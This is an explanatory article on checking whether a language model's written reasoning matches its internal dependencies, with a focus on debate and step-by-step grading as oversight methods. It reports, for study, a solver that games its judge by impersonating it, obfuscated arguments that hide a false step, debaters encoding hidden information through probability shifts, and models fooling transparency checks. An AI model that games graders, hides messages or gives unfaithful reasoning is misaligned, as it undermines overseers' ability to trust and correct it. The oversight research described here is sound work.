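# Checking a model's written argument against its internal dependencies in debate and oversight

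## The two structures being compared

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, usually write out some reasoning before they answer a difficult question. A reader can break that reasoning into premises and conclusions and draw an arrow from each premise to whatever it supports. The model's computation also has a structure, in which some sentences affect what the model writes later and others have no effect. Anyone who supervises an AI system by reading its arguments needs to know whether the two structures match. This matters most when the reader is less capable than the system, because the reader then has little besides the argument to rely on.

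### Written reasoning and its judges

A language model produces text in tokens, each a word or a piece of one. The network converts the text so far into long lists of numbers, called internal states, and uses them to compute a probability for every possible next token. The model picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The reasoning it writes before its answer is called its chain of thought. According to *The Weight of Silence* (2026), a study of wordless reasoning in chess models, each step of an ordinary chain has to become tokens, which the model reads back as text before it can act on them. But the model also reads back the prompt, and the procedure doesn't guarantee that the answer depends on the steps in between.

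Debate puts such text in front of a judge. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed a zero-sum game for two AI agents. Both see a question, each states an answer, and they take turns making short statements up to a limit. A human judge then picks the winner, following an instruction such as to choose whoever said the most useful true thing. The judge can also be an AI model weaker than the debaters, and *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) compares such judges with human ones. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, used a variant in which one model proposes a solution and a critic is free to agree or disagree. Irving and colleagues stressed that debate doesn't restrict how the agents work internally. They saw this as an advantage because a safety method that constrained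 the agents might make them weaker than unconstrained rivals. It also means the judge sees only the agents' statements and not the computation behind them.

Process supervision grades reasoning one step at a time. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contrasts it with an outcome reward, which is 1 if a checker accepts the final answer and 0 otherwise. A process reward is a sum, r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T, in which each term scores one step given the problem and the steps written so far. This gives finer feedback than an outcome reward, which provides only one coarse signal for a long chain, as *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) points out. The sum doesn't include internal states, so two models that write the same steps earn the same process reward even if they arrived at those steps differently.

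### The written argument graph

An argument map shows an argument as boxes and arrows. In *Graphionale* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a language model produces maps whose boxes hold premises, intermediate conclusions and a final conclusion, with one kind of arrow for support and another for objection. In mathematical terms, the map is a graph, the boxes are its nodes and the arrows are its directed edges. If no route along the arrows returns to its starting point, the graph is a directed acyclic graph (DAG). Such a graph suits reasoning better than a plain sequence because it can branch and merge. *LLMs Think with DAGs* (Zhong, He and colleagues, 2026) observes that several premises can jointly support one conclusion and that a later step can reuse an earlier result.

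In the written argument graph of a chain of thought, the nodes are the model's steps, and an edge runs from each premise to the conclusion that the text presents it as supporting. Researchers use different rules for drawing the edges. *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?* (2026) has a language model list a dependency wherever one step uses another's conclusion as a premise, give each dependency a confidence between 0 and 1, and omit those below 0.3. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (Liu, Zhang and Lei, 2026) instead defines a step's parents as a smallest set of earlier steps from which, together with the problem, the step follows. These rules can produce different edges when a chain mentions a number twice before using it, because the wording may point to the second mention even though the step follows from either one.

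Liu and colleagues assume that the graph has no cycles, because a cycle would make some step depend on a step the model had yet to write. That reasoning is sound for anything the model could have used, but a written argument can be circular or can state its conclusion before its reasons. In the original debate game, debaters give their answers before their statements, so the arrows from a debater's reasons to its answer point from later text to earlier text, and editing a reason can't change an answer already given. A comparison of the two structures therefore has to use reasoning that came before the answer.

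Even a carefully drawn argument map is a map of the text. *Glassbox* (Nowak, Bickov and colleagues, 2026) presents a chat system that shows an argument map beside each answer and has a panel of AI judges vote on it, using a rubric that includes validity, readability and completeness. In the demonstration, two of three judges rejected a first draft because its supporting points did not connect to the claim, and the model then repaired it. The repair improved the argument but did not necessarily bring the map closer to how the model reached its answer. Nowak and colleagues state that their maps show stated reasoning, not internal computation. Wang and colleagues also worry that a graph may give flawed or unfaithful reasoning more credibility than it deserves.

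### Two senses of internal dependency

An internal dependency exists between two steps when changing the earlier step, or its representation in the network, changes what the model produces at the later step. Changing the step and changing its representation are different experiments.

One method finds dependencies by editing the text. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) treat each sentence as a step. To test whether sentence 9 depends on sentence 4, they delete sentence 4, keep the other earlier sentences unchanged, and have the model generate sentence 9 again. If its meaning changes, sentence 9 depends on sentence 4. They ran the model without randomness in its choice of tokens, so only the deletion could explain a change. They call the dependencies found this way the model's "process" and the ones a reader perceives the "narrative".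 Human readers identified the real dependencies barely more often than chance.

The other experiment leaves the words unchanged and intervenes on the model's hidden states. *Bypassing the Rationale* (2026) tests whether the answer "actually route[s] through the hidden states" that belong to the chain's tokens. It uses activation patching to replace those states with states from a run without a chain of thought, then measures how far the probability of the answer falls. For comparison, it makes the same replacement at random other positions.

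Editing a written step and replacing the internal states behind it can give different results. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, tried both on the same puzzles, in which a small model, Qwen3-4B, follows a trail of facts about invented names. When they replaced a name in the written chain with another, the answer switched to the one the new name implied in 88.2% of cases. When they replaced only the internal states at the place where the model had written the name, the answer switched in 76.9%. The gap may arise because an edited sentence stays visible, so the model can detect the change and reason from it again, whereas patching the states leaves the text unchanged. Both figures measure dependence, so a claim that an answer "depends on" a step should specify whether it means the written text or the internal states.

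### Validity and faithfulness

An argument is valid if its conclusion follows from its stated premises, regardless of what produced the text. It is faithful if it correctly represents what the model's answer depended on. A chain of thought can have either property without the other.

A written argument can be valid but unfaithful. For example, if a prompt hints that the answer to a multiple-choice question is B, a model may write a correct derivation of B even though it would have chosen B whatever the derivation had shown. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes such cases as logically correct steps that have nothing to do with the true factors behind the conclusion. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) reports that they occur, summarising earlier experiments in which cues that the text never mentioned drove the answer. Conversely, a model that writes that 7 times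 8 is 54, adds 6, and answers 60 has made an arithmetic error, but its account is faithful if changing the 54 changes the answer. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025), a test set for judging chains of thought one at a time, treats a chain as faithful when it truthfully represents flawed but genuine reasoning.

A judge can assess an argument's validity by reading it. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argued in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that faithfulness can't be assessed this way, because human opinion of an explanation measures only its plausibility, meaning how convincing it is. People who understood the model well enough to recognise a faithful explanation would not need one. In their example, a court receives a prediction of reoffending with a convincing but unfaithful explanation, and believes the explanation. They also advised against treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no property, since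 any explanation simplifies and a determined critic will always find a counterexample. Because the model's process can't be inspected directly, researchers who want to measure degrees of faithfulness use stand-in measures. These rest on different assumptions and can lead to different conclusions, according to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026).

### A lorry and a bridge

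Edges are one thing to count. Suppose someone asks a model whether a bridge can carry a loaded lorry, and the prompt happens to include the remark "the engineer thinks it unsafe". The model writes:

- P1: The lorry weighs 18 tonnes.
- P2: Its cargo weighs 6 tonnes.
- C1: The total is 24 tonnes.
- P3: The bridge's limit is 20 tonnes.
- Answer: No.

The argument is valid, and its written graph has four edges. Suppose a researcher alters each item in turn. Changing either weight changes the total, and raising the limit to 40 changes the answer to yes. But changing the total to 14, which is below the limit of 20, leaves the answer at no. Deleting the engineer's remark changes the answer to yes, although the total of 24 still exceeds the limit.

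| Edge | In the text | In the tests |
|---|---|---|
| P1 → C1 | yes | yes |
| P2 → C1 | yes | yes |
| C1 → answer | yes | no |
| P3 → answer | yes | yes |
| Engineer's remark → answer | no | yes |

Precision is the share of written edges that the tests confirm, which here is 3 of 4. Recall is the share of measured edges that appear in the text, also 3 of 4. Zhong and colleagues use the same quantities to score graphs recovered from internal states, and combine them into a single number, F1, equal to 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Here F1 is also 3/4.

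*Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (Xin, 2026) distinguishes whether a chain of thought discloses an influence from whether the answer depends on the written steps. Recall falls when the argument leaves out an influence, such as the engineer's remark, and precision falls when it includes a step the answer doesn't depend on, such as the idle total.

The tests confirmed three of the four edges, but the one that failed, C1 → answer, is the only link between the two weights and the answer. Of the three written routes from a premise to the answer, only the one from P3 remains. An overseer who trusted the text would expect the model to let a 14-tonne load across, but the tests show that it would not.

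A harmless discrepancy could produce the same score. For example, a model's answer might depend on the total, but the model might take the cargo's weight directly from the prompt instead of from its own sentence P2. The written edge P2 → C1 would then be missing from the measured graph, and the measured edge prompt → C1 would be missing from the written one. Precision and recall would both be 3/4, even though the comparison of load with limit is intact. Researchers who reconstruct cause-and-effect graphs from data face a similar problem. *Graph-of-Thoughts for LLM Causal Discovery with a Fairness-Pathway Case Study* (2026) reports F1 over edges and separately checks whether each graph of Alzheimer's data preserves the one path that matters to its question, from sex through brain volume to a cognitive test score.

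### Three choices behind every check

Anyone checking a model's written argument against its internal dependencies has to decide what counts as a step, what counts as dependence, and how to score agreement.

**Steps.** *DAG-Math* (2025) observes that earlier work mostly defined steps by rule of thumb, as spans of text or as task-specific labels. How steps are defined can change the result. If the model had written "the total is 24 tonnes and the limit is 20" as one sentence, a sentence-level test would find that the answer depends on that sentence, because it depends on the limit. All three written edges would then pass, and precision would rise from 3/4 to 1, even though the answer still wouldn't depend on the total.

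**Dependence.** Besides choosing between text and internal states, a researcher has to decide what kind of change to make and what to hold fixed. The deletion test of Levy and colleagues cannot measure dependence between neighbouring sentences, because if the latest sentence is deleted, the model will write it again. In the bridge example, the test therefore cannot check P2 → C1 or P3 → answer, which are half the links in the written graph. It also considers only earlier reasoning steps as causes, so it would miss the engineer's remark, and measured recall would be perfect. *LIFT* (2025), which trains models to be more faithful, measures the effect of replacing a step both when the model rewrites the later steps and when they are kept as they were. The scores are typically higher when the model rewrites them. If the model works out its answer in the last step, changing an earlier step while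 the rest stays fixed has almost no effect.

Precision and recall measure agreement between the two graphs, giving every edge the same weight. Liu and colleagues instead estimate how much information the preceding steps contribute to each prediction, and report the fraction that comes from outside the step's written support. Precision and recall also depend on which graph is chosen as the reference. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) uses measured dependencies to predict the edges in the text, so what it reports as precision is called recall in the bridge example.

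## What debate and step-by-step grading ask of a written argument

Debate and process supervision work from the text alone, and they succeed if a false answer leaves a mistake there that someone can find. The value of looking inside the model therefore depends on how often the judge misses such mistakes, and on what the judge wants to know besides whether the answer is right.

### Narrowing a dispute to one claim

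Irving and colleagues base debate on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. In one of their examples, the debaters count primes. Suppose one debater, Alice, says there are 82,026 primes below 2²⁰ (1,048,576), which is one too many. The judge can't count them all, so Alice must also say how many are in the lower half of the range. If her total is wrong, her figure for at least one half is wrong too. Her opponent, Bob, names that half, and Alice splits it again. The judge only has to add and subtract until, after 20 halvings, the debaters disagree about whether a single number is prime, which the judge then tests.

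A full justification of the count would be a tree with a figure for every subrange, but the debate follows one branch of it. The general result uses the same economy. A procedure runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the question, which theorists treat as a rough standard of feasibility. PSPACE is the class of yes-or-no questions that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. For any such question q, the answer is yes exactly when a statement of this form is true:

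there is an x₀ such that for every x₁ there is an x₂ … such that H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1

H is a check that runs in polynomial time. In the debate, Alice chooses x₀, Bob chooses x₁, and so on, and the judge computes H at the end. Alice can always win if the statement is true, and Bob can always win if it is false, so with perfect players the winner shows which it is. The judge only has to run H once. A judge who reads one model's answer without an opponent can settle only questions in the class NP, which have the form "there is an x such that H(q, x) = 1".

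The proof does not specify how Alice finds her moves, so her argument need not resemble her computation. It also assumes that both players have unlimited computing power.

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano report debates between people in front of human judges, in which they revised the rules as debaters found loopholes. One loophole was that a debater could say something vague and later choose whichever meaning suited. They addressed this with cross-examination, in which the organisers save a copy of the debater at the moment it makes a statement. The opponent can later question that copy, which doesn't know which branch the debate has taken, and show the judge any conflicting answers. With this rule, and still with unlimited debaters, debate can settle questions in a larger class called NEXP, which includes questions whose proofs are exponentially long. Cross-examination tests whether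 a debater's statements agree with each other, but not what any of them depended on.

### One false step in a hundred

The same experiments revealed a problem that Barnes and Christiano could not fix. A dishonest debater can often build what they call an obfuscated argument, which contains a fatal error that neither side can locate. The debater picks a subclaim that is probably true if its answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if its answer is wrong, argues that the answer follows from it, and then does the same for the subclaim. After many repetitions, the debater either is defending something true or has collected enough plausible falsehoods to support its answer. Barnes and Christiano could build such arguments for all the physics questions they were studying.

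Suppose an argument has 100 steps and exactly one is false. A judge who checks one step at random has a 1% chance of finding the error. Checking ten different steps raises the chance to 10%, and the judge must check 50 to have an even chance. Finding no error in one step is also very weak evidence that the argument is sound. If the judge initially thinks the argument is equally likely to be sound or to have a single false step, one clean check raises the probability that it is sound to 50.25%, and ten raise it to 52.6%. Debate was supposed to spare the judge this search by having Bob, the opposing debater, do it. But if Bob is honest and can't find the error, he can only say that each step has a 1% chance of being wrong, which a dishonest Bob could also say about a sound argument.

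*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with a large number that is the product of two primes. One debater, Alice, says the number is prime. She divides the smaller integers into intervals and claims that none contains a factor. Both debaters can use a fast test to learn that a factor exists, but her opponent, Bob, would have to factor the number to say which interval contains it, and some encryption relies on that being infeasible.

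Barnes and Christiano considered an idea closely related to checking internal dependencies, which is to compare a debater's argument with the reasons that led to its belief. An obfuscated argument differs from those reasons, but they concluded that the comparison would not separate honest from dishonest debaters, because an honest debater's argument may differ from its reasons too. An expert often reaches an answer through concepts and intuitions that a layperson lacks, and then has to build a longer argument out of simpler pieces. So we should expect a mismatch between the argument and the computation from an honest expert as well as from a dishonest one.

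### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues responded to the problem by changing Bob's job from finding the false step to estimating probabilities. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, states how likely each is to be true. Alice then has to find a mistake in Bob's estimates by choosing a subclaim and saying whether his estimate is too high or too low. The debate continues inside that subclaim until human judgment settles the last one. Alice's reward is larger the further Bob's estimate is from the truth, but only if she gets the direction right.

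The 100-step argument consists of ten groups of ten steps. Bob gives each group a 1-in-10 chance of containing the error, and each step in the group Alice selects a 1-in-100 chance. If Alice can't locate the error either, she can do no better than guess. Leaving aside the weights the protocol gives to different rounds, if she always says Bob was too pessimistic about the group, she gains 1/10 nine times out of ten and loses 9/10 the other time, so her average gain is zero.

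The guarantee has two halves. An honest Alice can earn at least a known positive payoff on average, whatever Bob does. And for any dishonest Alice there is a Bob, using computation comparable to hers, who holds her average payoff down to roughly her share of correct answers times that same amount. The honest half needs two assumptions:

- **Provability.** A single debater can answer every subclaim correctly, for nearly all questions.
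- **Stability.** If the probability that each subclaim is wrong is at most ε, the probability that the conclusion changes is at most ρε, for some modest number ρ.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a claim that most studies support a drug. If two thirds of the studies do, ρ is 4. For an argument that fails if any one of 100 steps fails, ρ is 100, because a hundred 1% chances of error can add up to certainty. An honest argument this fragile loses because the protocol can't distinguish it from an obfuscated one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept that as a loss of usefulness, not safety. A July 2026 revision corrects an error in how an early version of their theorem defined stability. The number of subclaims per round, q, also has to stay small, because the bound on Bob's computation contains the factor 2^(3q), which is about a billion when q is 10.

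Provability resembles faithfulness but is weaker. It requires only that Alice could answer questions about each subclaim, and she might be able to do that without having used any of the subclaims to reach her conclusion.

Debate also depends on how the models are trained. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) shows that no useful guarantee for learning follows if each debater merely minimises its worst-case loss. In the worst case, one of the two debaters loses every round whatever it does, so all its strategies count as optimal. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) set out what a developer would have to show before relying on debate to make a system honest, though they don't think anyone can yet make a strong case of this kind. The developer would need a protocol that defeats obfuscated arguments, evidence that the models haven't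 held back winning strategies during training, and human judgments that reliably reward correct answers.

### Grading every step

Process supervision grades every step of an argument, so there is no need to search for the one false step. A 100-step argument therefore takes 100 judgments, whereas debate needs one. The method is closely associated with 2023 work by Lightman and colleagues, and it was still current in 2025 and 2026, when it had its own survey and was covered in a textbook on reinforcement learning.

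Even a grader who sees every step and passes each sound one 99% of the time will pass a flawless 100-step argument only 37% of the time, if its errors are independent. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) write in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* that researchers assess step graders by average performance, which can hide systematic failures that a model could exploit. They also describe a 2020 experiment in which each human judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges could flag some invalid arguments, but their verdicts on single steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable.

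Even a perfect grader would establish only that each step is correct given the steps before it, so it would pass every line of the bridge argument, including the unused total.

### Debate trials in 2026

Three trials from 2026 give an idea of what debate achieves when the judge sees only text.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, people chose between two statements about a scientific or technical subject, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. They then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, one assigned the true statement and the other the false one, and chose again. The researchers arranged for about half the judges to start with a mistaken view of the subject. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, compared with 50% for guessing. In consultancy, where a single model argued for one statement and answered the judge's questions,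 accuracy did not change significantly, going from 51.3% to 48.8%. Confidence-weighted votes by groups did better, rising from 45.8% to 65.3%. Results for AI judges were mixed. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, which was not statistically significant.

Elasky and colleagues had weaker models label stronger models' solutions as right or wrong, on 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles. They compared debate with a version in which the stronger model defended its solution and no critic replied. Adding the critic raised the judge's macro-F1, the average of its F1 scores for right and wrong solutions, by 7 to 16 points in three of five model pairings and had no effect in the other two. The critic helped when it was better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions and the judge checked the critic's claims. In one pairing where the critic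 didn't help, the judge had done its own checking in 67–82% of the reviewed correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16–31% with one.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, later added mathematics problems and restated the condition as a minimum capability for the judge. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) traces the idea that judges need to reach such a threshold to Irving and Askell in 2019. A commenter on *When does debate help a weak judge?* correctly objected that F1 can improve merely because a judge accepts fewer solutions. On an even mix of right and wrong solutions, a judge guessing at random has a macro-F1 of about 0.40 if it accepts 90% of them and 0.50 if it accepts half. But such a judge would also reject more correct solutions. On the three successful pairings, the critic cut the acceptance of wrong solutions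 by 7 to 10 points while the rejection of correct ones stayed roughly flat, so a shift towards rejecting solutions can't fully explain the improvement.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model, the solver, on debates about competition-style mathematics. A weaker, fixed model judged whether the final answer was correct. When the solver faced the judge alone, it learned to exploit the judge's errors, for instance by inserting remarks that impersonated the judge, and its accuracy fell as its reward rose. When a critic was trained alongside the solver, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when an answer checker replaced the judge. The critic needed a word limit, because without one it won almost every debate by writing at length. Having the solver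 write its solution in short numbered steps, without a critic, lowered peak accuracy, and performance then fell quickly.

In this trial, the model first reasoned in private and then wrote the solution that the judge and critic saw. So the argument they assessed was a second text, written after the model had had a chance to work out its answer.

### Debaters that inspect each other

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) describes a version of debate in which a model's internal computation can be used as evidence. Two copies of a model debate before a human judge. They can cross-examine earlier versions of each other and use transparency tools, which are methods for examining a network's internal states. A debater can win by inspecting its opponent and showing the judge evidence of deceptive or otherwise dangerous thinking.

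Hubinger had two doubts about the method. The second debater often has to defend an answer it considers less likely, so a rule against deception would need to permit that but forbid all other deception, and it is unclear how to write such a rule. Training is also difficult because debaters need to learn from examples of successful detection, and producing those seems to require the deceptive models that the method is meant to prevent.

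In a narrower version, debaters would show the judge which of the opponent's written steps actually affected its answer. Training examples would be easier to get, because researchers can experiment on ordinary models to find steps that have no effect. The difficulty with assigned sides would remain unless the critic were allowed to agree with the solution, as in the trial by Elasky and colleagues. A commenter complained that this format was no longer adversarial debate but a grader with extra scaffolding.

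Hubinger's proposal seems not to have been implemented. None of the three trials above gave the judge evidence from inside a debater. The judge in *Limited verification can hurt debate oversight* could ask another model whether the source text supported a debater's assertion, with a limit of up to five questions in the main tests. But that checks the assertion against a document, not against the debater's computation.

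### The case for an internal check

An argument for adding an internal check to debate or step-by-step grading needs four premises:

1. Judges can't check every step.
2. Knowing whether the model relied on a step tells the judge something useful.
3. Researchers can measure that reliance.
4. The measure stays accurate when developers train models against it.

Anyone can check the five lines about the bridge, and a proof assistant can check a formal proof of any reasonable length. But a judge can't check every step of a long informal argument, which is the kind where obfuscation is a threat. How much the unchecked steps matter depends on how many of their errors change the answer.

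Whether knowing about reliance is useful is much more open to dispute. A valid argument from true premises has a true conclusion, whatever produced it. A mathematician may guess a theorem before finding the proof, and the proof is just as good. Zhang and colleagues' method, verifiability without transparency, is based on this principle. A person gives a model a series of checks and accepts its claim only after it passes enough of them. If each check has a known minimum chance of exposing a false claim, and the person's error rate has a known upper limit, the method caps the probability of accepting a false claim, however the model behaves and without access to its internals.

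Debate with assigned sides makes the objection stronger, because a debater must defend its assigned answer whether or not it believes it. In the trial with human judges, one debater in every pair defended a false statement, and the judges still became more accurate. A check for arguments that don't reflect the model's own reasons could have flagged that debater each time, but it could equally have flagged an honest expert translating an intuition into simpler steps. It also wouldn't find the one false step in a hundred, because a model can rely on a false step as much as on a true one.

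The objection succeeds where the judge can test a claim well, but how well the judge can test it varies a great deal. A standard random test of a matrix product catches a wrong product at least half the time, so five independent tests miss the error at most about 3% of the time. If only one step of a 100-step argument is false, getting the chance of missing it below 5% takes 299 independent random checks, which is more work than reading the whole argument.

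A premise's origin matters most when the judge has to take the premise on the model's word. Suppose a debater says that an engineering report gives the bridge's limit as 20 tonnes, and neither the judge nor the opponent can see the report. If the debater would still write 20 even with the report's figure changed to 40, its statement is no evidence of what the report contains, however valid the rest of the argument is. Requiring debaters to quote their sources would remove the problem wherever the sources are available.

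In the other case, an overseer wants to predict what the model will do elsewhere. The bridge argument would mislead them, even though it is valid. Training raises the same concern, because rewarding a correct answer strengthens whatever computation produced it, including any part the argument leaves out. Buhl and colleagues propose to rely less on prediction by continuing to judge and retrain the system while it is in use. They limit this plan to settings where a few mistakes can do only limited damage.

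A correct verdict also may not explain why a debater chose its particular claims. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, analyse a protocol in which a debater reports a probability in each round and the judge tolerates small inaccuracies. The debater can shift its reports slightly in one direction to convey information about an unrelated matter and still win. The amount of information can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. They propose a partial remedy in which the cross-examiner checks the transcript for deviations that persist across rounds.

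Researchers can measure reliance in small settings, as in the puzzles about invented names, though the result varies with the method. But in the debate set-up of Kenton and colleagues, altering a step in the visible solution might leave the answer unchanged because the model had already worked it out in private. A useful measurement would have to cover the private reasoning too.

The least secure of the four premises is that a measure of reliance would remain reliable under training, because a model under pressure to pass a check may learn to pass it without changing how it reasons. Hubinger thought it could be very difficult to build transparency tools that still work when a deceptive model is trying to trick them. He suggested that checks would probably have to run during training to prevent deception from arising at all, but this also exposes the checks to training pressure.

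## What readers take the structure to be

If a reader could tell from the text alone which steps a model relied on, an overseer would not need to look inside the model to find them. Some researchers have studied how well people, or models acting as judges, agree on the way the steps of a written argument connect. Others have asked readers to predict which steps affected what a model wrote next, then tested the predictions experimentally.

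### Drawing the arrows

Long reasoning texts are messier than the five lines about the bridge, because a model may plan, doubt itself, abandon an approach or state one result several times. In *ReasoningFlow*, Lee, Agarwal and colleagues present a scheme for turning such a text into a graph. A node is usually a sentence, but a sentence whose clauses do different jobs becomes two nodes. The scheme has eight types of node for the model's text: reasoning, planning, reflection, fact, restatement, assumption, example and conclusion. It has 14 types of edge:

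| Group | Edge types | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reason | infer, execute, restate, elaborate-fact, exemplify | a premise and its result |
| Plan | proceed, verify, decompose, backtrack | a result and the decision to double-check it |
| Reflect | positive, negative, uncertain | a step and the remark "this seems off" |
| Validate | support, attack | a step and its later correction |

Only the "infer" edges match the arrows of a written argument graph. The scheme's "support" edges join two statements of the same result that the model reached independently. For each step, annotators look for the smallest set of earlier nodes that is enough to judge whether the step is right. If a premise appears several times, they draw the edge from its first appearance. This convention determines which mention of a repeated number a step is recorded as using.

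To find out whether people could apply the scheme consistently, four of the researchers annotated 31 solutions to mathematics, physics and chemistry problems, with two people working independently on each. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

Alpha is 1 when annotators always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than chance. Researchers often treat annotations with an alpha above 0.8 as highly reliable. Alpha was 0.885 for node types and 0.919 for edges, where the annotators had to agree on whether two nodes were connected and on the type of connection.

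Correcting for chance matters for edges because most pairs of nodes have none. Suppose two annotators examine 1,000 pairs and draw 20 edges each, and 18 of the edges match. They disagree on only 4 pairs, so their raw agreement is 99.6%. But two people placing 20 edges each at random would disagree on only about 39 pairs, so alpha is 1 − 4/39, or about 0.90. F1 for the same annotators is also 0.90, and the two measures are generally close when edges are rare.

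The annotators had devised the scheme themselves and started from the same division of the text into nodes, so outsiders starting from raw text would probably agree less. Even these annotators sometimes disagreed about whether a sentence was reasoning or planning, as with one that proposed using the midpoint formula to find a point's coordinates. This kind of disagreement also changes the type of edge leading into the sentence.

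Lee and colleagues then used Google's Gemini models to annotate 1,260 texts that five models wrote in answer to questions in competition mathematics, advanced science and public debate. On the hand-annotated set, the best model's edges had an F1 of 0.646 and an alpha of 0.677, so it agreed with people much less than people agreed with each other. For 289 of the texts, the better model's service kept failing, so the researchers used a weaker model, with an edge F1 of 0.583. When a person corrected 30 of the automatic graphs, the originals scored 0.869 against the corrected versions, but a person who starts from an existing graph is likely to leave doubtful edges in place.

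### Premises missing from the text

A graph of the text can contain only stated claims, and most arguments leave something out. The bridge argument omits the premise that a bridge can't safely carry more than its limit. Readers supply this premise without noticing, but the graph has no node for it.

Logicians call an argument with an unstated premise an enthymeme. Recovering such premises is a research problem, which *Identifying Implicit Premises for Logical Reconstruction of Argument Graphs* (2026) treats as part of reconstructing the graph. Even collecting good examples is hard. According to *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026), researchers made some collections by deleting a statement from complete arguments, and the resulting gaps differ from those that people leave naturally. Another project measured agreement by how similar the annotators'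 reconstructions were in meaning, so its figures are hard to compare with an alpha coefficient.

Unstated premises also limit what an experiment on the text can show. A researcher can delete the sentence about the lorry's weight and see what changes, but can't do the same for the premise about limits because no sentence states it. Evidence that the model used that premise would have to come from its internal states or from changes to the question.

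### Errors that never reach the answer

*ReasoningFlow* also uses the written edges to estimate how often false steps affect the answer. A Gemini model judged whether each reasoning step in the mathematics and science texts was correct, given the nearby steps that led to it. The researchers then followed the edges forward from each incorrect step. In the three models trained to reason at length, 79.6% of the incorrect steps never connected to a final answer, 6.0% connected to a correct answer, and 14.4% connected to a wrong one.

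These percentages appear to be plain averages over six combinations of model and question set, so 61 errors from one combination count as much as 3,398 from another. Pooling all 8,134 errors gives 82.8%, 6.0% and 11.2%. The pattern is also weaker in some models that don't produce long, self-correcting texts. When Qwen2.5-32B answered the mathematics questions, 62.7% of its incorrect steps fed into a wrong answer.

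The researchers checked 153 steps by hand that the judge had marked as errors. They found that 61.4% were clearly wrong, 19.0% were somewhat wrong and 19.6% were fine. They also checked 30 cases where an error seemed to go unused. A missing edge in the graph was the reason in only 10% of them, and most of the others were approaches the model had dropped or mistakes it had corrected. For one model's mathematics answers, the researchers had GPT-5.1 draw the graphs instead of Gemini. The share of errors that went unused barely changed, from 89.3% to 89.7%, but the share that contributed to a wrong answer fell from 7.0% to 1.1%. The finding that most errors go unused therefore looks solid, but the split among the remaining errors depends heavily on which model draws the graphs.

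In process supervision, correct scores for every step can still add up to a misleading score for the whole text. A grader that sums step scores penalises a mistake the model found and discarded as much as one its answer depends on. A rule that rejects any text containing an error would reject many sound solutions. Combining the step scores with the graph would help, by making an error count for more if there is a written path from it to the answer. Graders trained on tidy solutions also make mistakes on long texts. Between 24% and 51% of the errors they reported were in planning or reflection nodes, which under the scheme make no claim that could be false.

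The model's own remarks help a grader somewhat. In the same three models, 78.1% of the steps approved in a later remark were correct, compared with 45.6% of those rejected. But a result rejected in the text may still influence the model. The 79.6% is the share of errors that the written argument doesn't rest on, and the share that had no effect on the model could be quite different.

### Eighty readers and fifty questions

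Levy and colleagues tested whether people can see that second kind of connection. They had two models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3, solve 15 school mathematics problems, and both models answered all of them correctly. The researchers used the deletion test to find which sentences affected which later ones, and turned the results into 50 multiple-choice questions. Each question showed the reasoning up to a target sentence and marked four earlier sentences, only one of which would change the target if deleted. As a hint, participants saw how the changed target would begin.

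The 80 participants all had at least a bachelor's degree and spoke English as their first language. On average they answered 29.0% of the questions correctly, when guessing would give 25%. The best scored 48% and the worst 12%. A background in science, familiarity with AI and time spent on a question made no detectable difference. Participants did better on texts from DeepSeek-R1 (37.8%) than on those from Qwen-3 (20.9%). The Qwen-3 score is below chance, which suggests that something about those texts drew readers towards the wrong sentences.

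Pooling the answers helped a little. On 25 of the 50 questions, at least half the participants chose the same sentence. Levy and colleagues give the accuracy of those majority choices as 42% in their abstract and 40% in their results. Only 40%, or 10 correct answers, is possible for 25 questions, since 42% would be 10.5. Random guessing would get at least 10 of the 25 right about 7% of the time, so the result might be luck.

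One of their examples raises doubts about what the test measures. James runs three 60-metre sprints, three times a week, and the question is how far he runs in total. The target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The four options are:

- A: a remark that James is doing sprints
- B: a restatement of the problem, including the 60 metres
- C: "Hmm, let me break this down step by step."
- D: a suggestion to start by understanding the components

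The correct answer is C. Without it, the model doesn't mention the length of a sprint at this point and instead begins, "So first, maybe I should find". Option B looks right because it contains the fact that the target repeats, but the prompt also contains that fact, so the model can still find it when B is removed.

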